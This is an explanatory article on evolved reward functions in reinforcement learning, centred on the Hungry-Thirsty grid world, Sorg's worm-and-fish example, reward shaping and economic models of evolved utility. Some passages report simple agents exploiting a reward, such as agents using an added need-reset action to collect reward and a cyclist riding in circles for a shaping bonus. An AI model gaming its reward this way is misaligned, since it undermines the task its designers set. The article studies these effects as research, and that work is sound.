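# Do evolved reward functions develop drives such as hunger and thirst, and do they differ from fitness?

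## Reward, fitness and drives: the question and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a number, its reward. A reward function is the rule that turns what happens into that number. Usually an engineer writes the rule by hand. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have used a search process to choose it instead. They try many reward functions, let an agent learn from each one over a simulated life, score that life, and keep the function whose agents score best. The score is called fitness, after the reproductive success of animals. Researchers often call the winning reward functions evolved, though in some of the best-known experiments a computer works through a long list of candidates without any breeding or mutation.

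In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied a simulated agent that lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for each time step on which it is not hungry, which in practice means for each meal. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. If a researcher selects reward functions only by how much their agents eat, it is not obvious in advance whether the winning function will also reward drinking.

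In that experiment, selection built in a reward for water itself. This is much more surprising than learning to seek water. An agent whose reward function rewards only food can still learn to do that, because water leads to food.

### Learning within one life

At each time step the agent is in some state, which in the grid world consists of its two coordinates and whether it is hungry and thirsty. It takes an action (a move, eat or drink), the world passes to a new state, and the reward function issues a number. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Learning changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the long run, and most algorithms measure the long run by a discounted sum:

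r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Singh and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps later counts for about 37 percent as much. The agent discounts rewards this way, but fitness in their experiments is a simple total, so a meal late in life adds as much to it as an early one.

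A value function is the agent's learned estimate of this discounted sum. The agents on the grid use an algorithm called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. When the agent has taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, it replaces the old estimate with

(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

where the maximum runs over the actions b available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The square bracket adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action. Value therefore travels backwards, from the step that paid to the steps that led there. Suppose that eating pays 1, that nothing else pays, and that the walk from water to food takes ten steps. After enough meals the agent's estimate for the state just after drinking will include about 0.9 (0.99 to the tenth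 power) for the next meal alone. Drinking has never paid anything, and the agent goes to the water all the same.

Psychologists would call the food in this example a primary reward, one built in from birth, and the water a secondary reward, an event that acquires value during life because it predicts primary reward. In a learning agent, the reward function corresponds to primary reward and the value function to secondary reward. The question about water is therefore whether the search makes drinking a primary reward by adding a reward for it to the reward function, so that it is present from the first time step of every life.

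### Search across lives

The search over reward functions runs as an outer loop around the agent's learning. For each candidate reward function, the experimenter draws an environment at random, starts an agent whose value estimates are close to zero, lets it learn until its life ends, and records its fitness. The experimenter repeats this in other environments and averages the results before moving to the next candidate. The candidate with the highest expected fitness is the optimal reward function of that search. The agent learns from the reward function and never receives its fitness score, which is used only to choose among reward functions.

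One obvious reward function copies fitness. It gives a fixed reward when the agent eats and a lower one at all other times, regardless of thirst. Most of this research uses such a fitness-based reward as the benchmark, since a designer would probably write it down first.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, published a year after the grid-world study, Singh, Lewis and colleagues described the arrangement as two nested searches and predicted that each would capture different facts. Every environment on the grid contains food and water, and thirst always blocks eating, so a reward for drinking can help in every life. The corners that hold the food and water change from one life to the next, so a reward for standing in the north-east corner would help some agents and mislead others. The agent has to learn the corners for itself and stores them in its value function.

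Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, writes that an event becomes a primary reward over many generations to the extent that it predicts reproductive success, just as an event becomes a secondary reward within a lifetime to the extent that it predicts primary reward. Alongside this, he cites the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who asked in 2006 why people want anything other than descendants, given that evolution selects only for leaving descendants.

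### Where an animal's reward comes from

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning is misleading for animals, because nothing in an animal's environment gives it a numerical reward. The diagram shows reward passing from the environment to the agent, and it places the critic, the component that scores what the agent does, in the environment.

Barto fixes this by moving the boundary between agent and environment. The agent is only the part of the animal that learns from reward, and everything else is that part's environment, including the muscles, the blood and much of the brain. The external environment is everything outside the body, and the internal environment is everything inside the body except the learning part. The critic belongs to the internal environment, so all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system.

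The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz uses "reward" for the objects and events that make an animal come back for more, and "reward signal" for what certain neurons produce in response. Water is a reward in his sense, while the number r in the formulas above is a reward signal. Computer scientists commonly use "reward" for both. When an animal drinks, the signal depends on the state of its body as well as on the water, so the same mouthful may produce little or no signal once the animal is no longer thirsty. Barto also allows for signals with no outside trigger, as when someone recalls a pleasant memory.

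### Hull's drives and Harlow's monkeys

Psychologists have long described thirst as a drive, a motivation that rises with a bodily deficit and falls when the animal corrects it. Clark Hull, an American psychologist, developed this idea into an influential theory in books published between 1943 and 1952. His primary drives were hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. In his theory, each drive energises behaviour, and a fall in the drive acts as primary reward for whatever the animal did just before. All other motives get their force from learned association with these few. Hull took the underlying principle from physiology, where Walter Cannon had coined the term homeostasis for the processes that hold bodily conditions roughly constant.

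On this account, water rewards a thirsty animal because it reduces thirst. The theory does not explain why animals have these drives and no others. Modern homeostatic models, which compute reward from the body's distance to a set point, have the same gap. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, note that these models leave the set points to evolution, and that in AI research the engineer supplies the reward function. Experiments that search for reward functions address where those functions come from, which both approaches take as given.

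Hull's theory had difficulty explaining behaviour that reduced no deficit. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles that gave them no food or water. Other experimenters found that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. In 1985 Edward Deci and Richard Ryan grouped such results under intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself rather than for a specific outcome (extrinsic motivation).

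Most psychologists rejected the Hullian explanation that exploration is a secondary reward, which took on some of the value of food the animal once found while exploring. Singh and colleagues review two reasons for this. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they can have had much chance to associate exploring with food or comfort. Second, a secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore continues to motivate animals even when no primary reward follows. The second reason seems stronger, because an experimenter can control what follows exploration in a laboratory animal, while nobody can fully reconstruct what an infant has already learned. Exploring does help an animal find food and escape routes, but the two reasons suggest that evolution built in the motive to explore, so each animal does not have to learn it.

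Harlow and his co-workers responded by adding a "manipulation drive" to Hull's list. In 1959 the psychologist Robert White objected that such additions would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition. Exploration meets no need of the tissues, and no final act satisfies it as a meal satisfies hunger. An increase in the supposed drive can also be rewarding, since an exploring animal seeks out novelty. White thought the homeostatic theories were incomplete rather than wrong, and he proposed a separate motive toward competence, by which he meant dealing effectively with the environment.

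### A trap in the word "intrinsic"

Singh and colleagues call a reward for relieving thirst extrinsic, though a newcomer would expect it to count as intrinsic because thirst is a condition of the body. Their heading for the water experiment is "Emergent Extrinsic Reward for Water", and they keep "intrinsic" for a second experiment, in which the winning reward function rewards agents for opening boxes. "Internal" and "intrinsic" are separate ideas in their work. All reward signals are internal, for the reasons given above, so a signal's location does not distinguish intrinsic rewards from extrinsic ones.

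In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis propose a continuum between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, based on how directly the rewarded behaviour bears on evolutionary success. Sex is near the extrinsic end and childhood play near the intrinsic end, though both are only predictors of success. Barto, Singh and Lewis reject two other ways to distinguish these rewards. The first calls a reward signal extrinsic if it comes from outside the agent, but no reward signal does. A reward for food depends on the food and on how full the animal is, and a reward for curiosity depends on an outside event and on how well the animal could predict it. The second equates intrinsic reward with secondary reward, but the evidence on exploration counts against that, and both extrinsic and intrinsic rewards are primary.

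By that standard, the label on the water experiment is a little awkward. Drinking adds nothing to fitness on the grid; it only makes later meals possible. In the box experiment, an agent that opens a box with food in it can eat on the next step, so in that case at least, opening a box is closer to a meal than drinking is. In one version, though, food is missing for the first half of life, and there the link is very remote. The labels seem to be based on the animal behaviour each experiment brings to mind as much as on any measured distance from fitness.

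*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead defines a reward as intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden properties of the environment. The agents on the grid observe their own thirst, so the reward for water would be intrinsic under this definition. Many engineers use "intrinsic" even more loosely, for any reward added to the one that defines the task.

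### Difference in form and conflict in outcome

An evolved reward function can "diverge" from fitness in two senses. It differs from fitness in form if it rewards events that fitness does not count, such as drinking when fitness counts only meals. This difference does not imply that anything has gone wrong. A reward function conflicts with fitness in outcome if the behaviour an agent learns from it yields less fitness than another available reward function would have given. On the grid, the winning reward function differs from fitness in form but produces more meals than any fitness-based one. Some losing candidates reward not being thirsty so heavily that their agents seldom eat, so they also conflict with fitness in outcome.

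The same reward function can differ harmlessly from fitness in one environment and conflict harmfully with it in another. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for reward functions that would help an agent learn small puzzles with keys and doors. The selected function rewards the agent for finishing a puzzle, and also for seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. It treats each of these additional events as relieving a need. On one of the puzzles used in the search, the success rate averaged over all of training was 0.84 with this function and 0.29 when only finishing was rewarded.

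Metoyer then trained new agents on the same puzzle with an added action that had not existed during the search. It set all the needs to zero without penalty, so agents could use it to collect the reward for relieving them. Average success fell to 0.14, compared with 0.83 in matching runs without the action. It was also lower than the 0.29 for agents rewarded only for finishing, but those agents came from a separate set of runs, and Metoyer did not plan a statistical test of that difference.

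The conflict appeared only after the environment had changed. We would expect this because a search that scores candidates by fitness discards those that do badly in the environments it uses. If the search tries every candidate and the candidates include fitness-based rewards, the winner will do at least as well as those rewards in those environments, apart from sampling error. Most experiments on evolved rewards test the winner in the same setting used to select it, so they measure how the evolved reward differs in form from fitness.

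## Theory: why a reward unlike fitness can produce more of it

The search over reward functions has an exact definition. In slightly different notation, Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)], where h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩ and M ~ P

R is the set of candidate reward functions, and r is one of them. A is the learning agent, with a fixed algorithm, memory and learning rate, and A(r) is that agent learning from r. P is a distribution of environments, M is one environment from it, and ~ means "is a random draw from". The history h records everything the agent observed and did in M over its life, and ⟨A(r), M⟩ is the distribution of histories that could result. F(h) is the number that measures the fitness of that life. E averages F(h) over the draw of the environment and over chance events within the life. Argmax returns the candidate with the highest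 average.

The reward function can affect fitness only through h, that is, through the agent's behaviour, so two reward functions that produce the same behaviour get the same score even if they reward different things. The formula also includes the agent, so the best reward function for one agent may not be the best for another.

By definition, r* is the reward in R that produces the most fitness, so if R includes the fitness-based reward, r* does at least as well. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that this holds even when the agent discounts the future and fitness does not. But the same argument would apply to a search over learning rates, and it gives no reason to expect that a reward for water, or for anything else that fitness does not count, will ever produce more fitness than the fitness-based reward.

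Another reward can lead a learner to strictly more fitness than rewarding fitness itself only if two conditions hold. The learner must fall short of the best possible behaviour when it is rewarded for fitness, and R must contain a reward that makes up part of the shortfall. Sorg notes that the second condition is not obviously easy to meet, since an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others.

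### Worms, fish and the length of a life

Sorg's thesis gives an example of how a gain can arise. A Q-learning agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to the agent's fitness, and eating a fish adds 1. The agent can eat worms on the spot, but it gets a fish only if it reaches the fish corner with an uneaten worm as bait. It acts at random on about a tenth of its steps, so it sometimes eats the bait on the way. Eating worms is therefore much easier to learn than fishing.

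Sorg looked for the best reward function at each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Each candidate consisted of three numbers: the reward for eating a fish, for eating a worm, and for any other step. For comparison, he gave other agents a fitness-based reward and allowed a constant to be added to all three of its numbers. The constant matters because the agent's value estimates start at zero. If every reward is slightly negative, untried actions look better than tried ones, so the agent explores more.

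In lives shorter than about 12,000 steps, the agent has no time to learn to fish, and the best reward function gives a small reward for eating worms and none for eating fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, so the best reward function gives a large reward for worms and a penalty for fish. From 26,000 steps, it gives a large reward for fish and a large penalty for worms, which stops the agent from eating the worms it needs as bait. Agents with the best fitness-based reward do not switch to fishing until lifetimes reach about 40,000 steps.

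The winning reward functions did better at every lifetime, though the advantage was small below 26,000 steps. In the middle range, an agent that dislikes fish therefore ends up slightly fitter than one whose reward function ranks fish above worms, as fitness does. Whether the dislike helps depends on how the agent learns and how long it lives. When Sorg made the agent act at random more often, which makes fishing harder to learn, the best reward function favoured worms up to longer lifetimes. An agent that knew the whole grid from birth could start fishing at once and would not need to dislike fish.

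### Six agents

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) turns this into a general claim by comparing six agents. They differ in what the designer can choose about the reward function and about the agent's settings, the table's term for everything else about the agent, such as how far ahead it plans or how fast it learns. The designer always judges the result by fitness.

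| | The designer's usual settings | Best settings within limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | A | B | C |
| Best reward in the search | D | E | F |

Giving the designer more choices cannot lower the best attainable score, so that score rises or stays the same as one moves right or down in the table. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. We can't rank C against E this way, because the designer of C can freely choose the settings but not the reward, while the designer of E can choose any reward in the search but only from limited settings.

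Sorg and colleagues conjecture that B < E ≤ C for many environments and many kinds of limit. In other words, a bounded agent often does strictly better with a reward of its own than with the fitness-based one, but never better than an unbounded agent rewarded for fitness.

They also make a second conjecture, that a separate reward gives an unbounded agent no advantage. In print, the conjecture is that E and F do not differ, which looks like a slip for C and F. They argue that unbounded agents can already maximise the fitness-based reward, and this applies to C and F but not to E, which is bounded. The printed version also conflicts with their results. In one foraging test, a bounded agent with the best reward they found ate 0.0745 worms per step, and an unbounded agent ate 0.1153. Sorg's thesis, which leaves out the first column and reletters the rest, makes the claim about the two unbounded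 agents.

The claim can be proved once the letters are corrected. The unbounded settings include every rule for choosing an action from a history, and C uses the best of them. F also acts by one of these rules, whatever its reward, so it cannot beat C. By the ordering, C cannot beat F either, so they are equal. It follows that E ≤ C, which could not be concluded from the ordering alone. Only B < E remains a conjecture, and it depends on the environment and on the agent's limits.

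An unbounded agent here follows the best rule, which has the distribution of environments built in and explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. A Q-learning agent with a fast computer and unlimited memory is still bounded, because it starts life knowing nothing and has to use part of that life to learn. Singh and colleagues note that, given long enough in a stable environment, their simulated Q-learning agents would reach the fitness-maximising policy with a simple fitness-based reward. But fitness counts the whole life, including the time it takes to learn.

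A reward unlike fitness may also bring no gain if the agent is too limited to respond to it. When Sorg and colleagues varied how far ahead an agent could plan, they found gains only at intermediate depths. Agents that did not plan at all gained nothing, and neither did agents that planned eight or more steps ahead, which was far enough to reach food from anywhere.

### Rewards that cancel out

To speed up learning, engineers often add rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. Sorg describes a simulated cyclist that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 with a small bonus for riding towards its goal. Without a matching penalty for riding away, the cyclist rode in circles.

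Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Suppose that the potential is 1 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is, and that γ is 0.99. A drink that ends thirst earns a bonus of 0.99. If thirst returns on the very next step, the agent loses 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the total is zero. If the agent stays free of thirst for one step in between, it pays 0.01 for that step, and the total is 0.99 − 0.0099 − 0.9801, which is again zero.

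The same cancellation happens on any path. Over a long life, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the agent's starting state, and nothing the agent does can change that amount. The bonus therefore does not change how policies rank. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. A plain reward of 0.99 for every drink is one example. Nothing later cancels it, so it may be worth staying near the water even if that means missing some meals.

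A shaping bonus does affect an agent that is still learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values already include the potential. The bonus therefore gives the agent a head start that gradually fades with experience. Singh and colleagues argue that shaping therefore cannot account for intrinsic motivation, which persists in animals as hunger does.

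That argument applies to agents that learn or plan over long periods. If an agent looks only d steps ahead, the bonuses in its calculation do not cancel completely but leave γᵈΦ(s_d), which depends on the state the agent expects to reach. A preference for high-potential states can therefore last the agent's whole life. Even so, Sorg found agents and environments for which the best shaping bonus is worse than the best unrestricted reward.

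Hull's idea that a fall in a drive is rewarding comes close to this cancelling form. Suppose that relief from thirst gives a reward of 1 and the return of thirst gives −1. A drink followed by k steps without thirst is then worth 1 − γᵏ, or just under 0.1 if k is 10 and γ is 0.99. About nine tenths of the reward for relief has cancelled, and the rest is equivalent to a small reward for each step without thirst. If the return of thirst carries no penalty, the drink is worth the full 1.

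### What economists found

Economists use "utility" for the quantity that a person's choices maximise, and some have asked what utility natural selection would favour. In their models, utility serves as a built-in reward function.

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, explains why animals should have utility functions at all. He uses a bandit problem, in which an individual chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. An inherited habit of picking one option works only where that option stays the best. An individual whose utility comes from the rate at which each option produces expected offspring can adapt quickly to any payoffs, using a rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities. Robson also shows that any rule that is optimal for all possible payoffs must implicitly contain this utility function.

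In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) summarise Robson's argument that offspring are too few to learn from. An individual that has to discover which local foods are best would learn very slowly if only descendants counted as reward. It learns faster if certain nutrients are rewarding in themselves, because then it can learn from every meal. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary theory. This objection calls for caution about how human utility actually evolved, more than about the bandit result.

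Samuelson and Swinkels look at mistaken beliefs. In their model, an individual chooses once whether to accept or reject an option, such as food that is risky to get. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It does not know p or q but gets a signal of each, and it has to interpret both signals by the same rule, even if one is much more reliable than the other. Survival has a utility of 1, and selection can attach an additional utility y to accepting. The individual accepts if y + δ is greater than zero, where δ is its estimate of p − q.

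They prove that the value of y with the highest fitness satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

The left side is the true average advantage of accepting when the individual is exactly undecided. If this is positive, the individual is turning down options it should accept, and a higher y would help. If the individual interprets its signals correctly, the best y is zero, and only survival should carry utility.

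In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the individual sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but its signal is random noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the individual treats both signals as accurate, the best utility for accepting, y, is 1/3. This raises its chance of survival from 50 percent, with no utility for accepting, to 52.5 percent. If it knew that q was 1/3, it would survive 55.6 percent of the time and would need no utility for accepting.

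These individuals correspond to agents A, D and C in the table above. Any other rule for interpreting the signals also gives 50 percent, as long as a stronger signal always gives a higher estimate and the same rule applies to both. B therefore scores 50 percent as well. Since E does at least as well as D, B < E is certain in this case.

The utility of an act therefore need not match its value to fitness. The utility corrects the individual's error about that value, and only when the individual is nearly undecided. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, courtship needs no utility of its own if the individual enjoys sex and knows what leads to it. By the same reasoning, an agent that already knew it had to drink before it could eat would need no reward for water.

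Selection could improve the individual's beliefs instead. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder, because a small mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more, but an inborn understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take an enormous number of changes. This seems right for nutrition but is less clear for facts that an animal can learn quickly. Their model doesn't include learning, only a fixed rule for interpreting signals.

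Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, describe conditions under which the right utility function makes up the whole shortfall. Suppose that the best action is a number x that nobody knows exactly. The species' history supports one estimate, n, and the individual's own observations support another, m. The best choice is the weighted average λn + (1 − λ)m, where λ is between 0 and 1 and is larger the more precise n is relative to m. The individual does not know n. But if its utility is

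fitness − [λ / (1 − λ)] (x − n)²

then it will choose exactly this average while knowing only m. It simply finds actions far from n unpleasant. The multiplier in front of the penalty is 1 when the two estimates are equally precise and 9 when λ is 0.9, so utility departs furthest from fitness where inherited information is most reliable. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. There is rarely a good reason to approach a bear, whereas there are often good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker on the spot is better placed to judge them.

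In the models so far, the utility function stays the same for life. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument for ranking actions, and conclude that selection favours one that measures success against a reference point that moves with what the individual can expect to achieve. Like a scale, happiness needs a range that fits what it measures. A letter scale can show the difference between two envelopes, but a bathroom scale cannot. In their model, happiness keeps returning to its long-run average, and habits and comparisons with other people are special cases of the moving reference point.

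Foreseeing these adjustments may lead an individual to make worse choices. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that selection can reduce this problem by separating the utility that guides a decision from the utility felt afterwards. This could explain why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

### Does reward rise with fitness?

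Evolutionary models of behaviour often assume that outcomes that add more to fitness are always more rewarding. Teichmann, Alonso and Broom (2015), in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, doubt that animals simply maximise reward, and write that the general relationship between reward and fitness has yet to be established. They model a predator whose energy intake exactly offsets its losses, and calculate how nourishing its prey must be. Prey must be more nourishing when it is scarce or toxic. But their formula defines the reward from prey as its contribution to fitness minus the harm from its toxins, so the model assumes a close link between reward and fitness and cannot test it.

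The assumption does not always hold. In Sorg's grid world, eating a fish adds 25 times as much to fitness as eating a worm, yet when the agent lives for 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward function rewards eating worms and punishes eating fish. In Rayo and Becker's model, the same success brings less happiness once the individual expects it.

The assumption that reward rises with fitness holds better as a rough tendency. In a simple version of Samuelson and Swinkels' model, the expected advantage of accepting is a + bδ, and the best utility for accepting is a/b. This utility is higher when a is higher, meaning that accepting is more valuable on average, or when b is lower, meaning that the individual's estimate is less informative. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that the urge to blink is almost impossible to resist because people are unlikely ever to have reliable evidence that they should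 stop. Assuming that reward rises with fitness may therefore introduce little error in a foraging model that compares similar foods about which the animal is equally well informed.

Comparing situations is riskier when the quality of the animal's information differs between them. Samuelson and Swinkels contrast a steak within reach with one at the end of a hunt. A hunter may have good current information about the dangers of the hunt, but is a poor judge of whether it is safe to skip a meal, because famine can return after many good years. A single utility for steak has to be a compromise between the two situations. They show that adding displeasure at leaving a visible steak uneaten can help, because it pushes the individual to eat what is in front of it without also pushing it into dangerous hunts. The reliability of the individual's beliefs, rather than the steak's value to fitness, explains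 this displeasure.

Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and birth rates fell, as evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other things. This counts against a steady relationship between reward and fitness today, but contraception and modern wealth are recent, so it is weak evidence about the conditions in which human rewards evolved. Testing the assumption directly would require measuring separately how rewarding different events are to an animal and how much each adds to its lifetime reproduction. Both are available in a simulation, because the researcher writes the fitness function and the search returns the reward function.

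## Thirst in a grid world where only eating counted

Singh and colleagues ran their 2009 water experiment in a grid world now called the Hungry-Thirsty domain. Researchers still use it to test methods for choosing rewards, as in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025).

### The rules of the grid

Barriers divide the 6 × 6 grid into four rooms of 3 × 3 squares, and the agent moves between rooms through gaps. At the start of each life, food appears in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stay there until the life ends. The barriers make some of the twelve possible arrangements much harder than others. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) gives the distance between two corners of this grid as 5, 7, 10 or 15 steps.

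The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Moves sometimes fail, leaving the agent in place. Eating works only at the food and drinking only at the water. A meal stops hunger for one time step. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty, and fitness counts only the steps on which it is not hungry.

An agent that drinks and then walks straight to the food often becomes thirsty again before it arrives. Its chance of arriving in time is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, if the food is 5 steps away, and only 21 percent if the food is 15 steps away. If thirst returns on the way, the agent has to turn back. If it arrives in time, it can eat on every step until thirst returns, for an average of ten meals. (These figures, and the other calculations about thirst below, follow from the rules but are not in the 2009 paper.) A good agent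 therefore goes back and forth between food and water, and many of its trips fail.

### The search

Each agent used Q-learning over a single life of 75,000 steps, with no restarts. Its value estimates started between −0.001 and 0.001, and it acted at random on a fixed fraction of its steps.

The reward could depend on the agent's hunger and thirst but not on its position, so a reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues limited the values these numbers could take, which left 3,240 reward functions, and tried them all.

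They also tried several learning rates and several rates of random action with each reward function, and kept the best average fitness. This makes the comparison fairer, since a reward function could not rank lower just because the learning rate did not suit it. The discount factor and the starting values were the same for every candidate. In the table of six agents above, this experiment compares B with E.

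Singh and colleagues distinguish three classes of reward function, each more general than the one before:

- A simple fitness-based reward gives a positive number when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise.
- A fitness-based reward gives any one number when the agent is not hungry and any other number when it is hungry. Both can be negative, but thirst makes no difference.
- An unrestricted reward can give a different number for each of the four combinations.

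Many unrestricted reward functions led to more meals than the best fitness-based one throughout the agent's life. The best simple fitness-based reward did very poorly. Singh and colleagues plot these differences without stating their size, but report that they are statistically significant (p < 0.00001). The result is therefore an instance of B < E, which remained a conjecture in general.

### The winning reward

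The best of the 3,240 reward functions gave these rewards at each time step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This function gives a hungry agent a lower reward when it is thirsty than when it is not. Only drinking ends thirst, so a hungry agent's reward rises as soon as it drinks, even if it has never eaten. The function does not directly reward water or the act of drinking. The agent still has to learn where the water is and that drinking there helps.

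Singh and colleagues call the difference between the two numbers in the top row the thirst penalty. Here it is −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04. They grouped all the reward functions by thirst penalty and plotted the highest fitness in each group. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly on both sides. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty.

That last result also makes it unlikely that the winner was just lucky. With thousands of candidates and noisy fitness estimates, a few will beat any benchmark by chance, but those few would include about as many functions that reward thirst as functions that penalise it.

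In the bottom row, which covers states just after a meal, the order is reversed, and the agent gets more reward when it is thirsty than when it is not. Singh and colleagues leave these states out of their measure of the penalty because the agent is rarely in them.

Another reason not to read much into the reversal is that the agent cannot control which of the two rewards it gets for a meal. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, so it can be thirsty and not hungry only if thirst returns on the same step as a meal, which happens at about one meal in ten. Its choices therefore depend on the average reward for a meal, which is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55. Many other pairs of rewards have the same average and would favour the same behaviour, so the search had little basis for choosing among them.

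One agent in Singh and colleagues' study learned to head for the water when it was hungry and thirsty, and for the food when it was hungry but not thirsty. After learning, it left the corridor between the water and the food only when it acted at random. Its policy in the other two rooms was mostly random because it had rarely visited them.

### Why a larger penalty costs meals

A rough calculation shows how the numbers in the winning function balance. After a drink, the agent stays free of thirst from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and it discounts each later step by 0.99. If it stays hungry, the penalty that one drink saves is worth about

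0.04 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.37

A meal is worth roughly 0.5, so a drink is worth a little less than one meal. If the penalty were 0.4, a drink would be worth 3.7, or about seven meals.

This does not yet show that the agent would eat less, because it also has to drink to be able to eat. Instead of going back and forth between food and water, an agent could stay at the water and keep drinking, in which case it would never be thirsty and never eat. The winning reward function would give it −0.01 on every step. An agent that goes back and forth gets meals but is thirsty on the way back to the water. The table below shows how large the thirst penalty can be before staying at the water earns more reward. It keeps the other numbers of the winning function and assumes that moves never fail, that the agent never acts at random and that constant drinking prevents thirst completely.

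| Steps between food and water | Share of lives | Meals per drink | Thirsty steps per drink | Largest penalty at which the agent should still go for food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 1/6 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 1/6 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 0.13 |

The table leaves out discounting, which lowers these limits only slightly. With a penalty of 0.04, going for food is worthwhile in every arrangement. With a penalty of 0.4, an agent that maximised its reward would stay at the water and never eat in half of all lives. The same reward function has to work for every arrangement, so the longest walks limit the penalty most.

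This explains why penalties of several tenths do badly, but not why the best penalty is 0.04 rather than, say, 0.1. Failed moves and random actions make trips longer, which lowers all the limits. The calculation also compares finished policies and leaves out the time an agent needs to learn them.

People who design rewards by hand make the same mistake. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write reward functions for this task, some on the original grid and some on a smaller one. One participant chose −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for hungry and not thirsty, 0.5 for not hungry and thirsty, and 1.0 for neither. This function gives an agent 0.5 on every step for standing at the water, even though its ranking of the states looks sensible. It worked when food and water were in adjacent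 corners, but when they were in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay hungry but not thirsty. Only 47 percent of the participants wrote a reward function that still worked with food and water in opposite corners.

### Do optimistic starting values explain the gain?

The winning reward function might help mainly because it contains small negative rewards, with thirst playing little part. As in Sorg's worm and fish example, slightly negative rewards make untried actions look better than tried ones. For a Q-learning agent that never restarts, subtracting a constant k from every reward has the same effect on behaviour as adding k / (1 − γ) to every starting value. With γ at 0.99, a constant penalty of 0.05 is equivalent to starting every estimate 5 higher. Such an "optimistic" agent keeps trying new actions until experience lowers its estimates.

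Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why the best simple fitness-based reward did so badly. It gives zero whenever the agent is hungry, so it cannot make the agent optimistic. The agent may have to drink, cross several rooms and eat before it gets any reward, and until then it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

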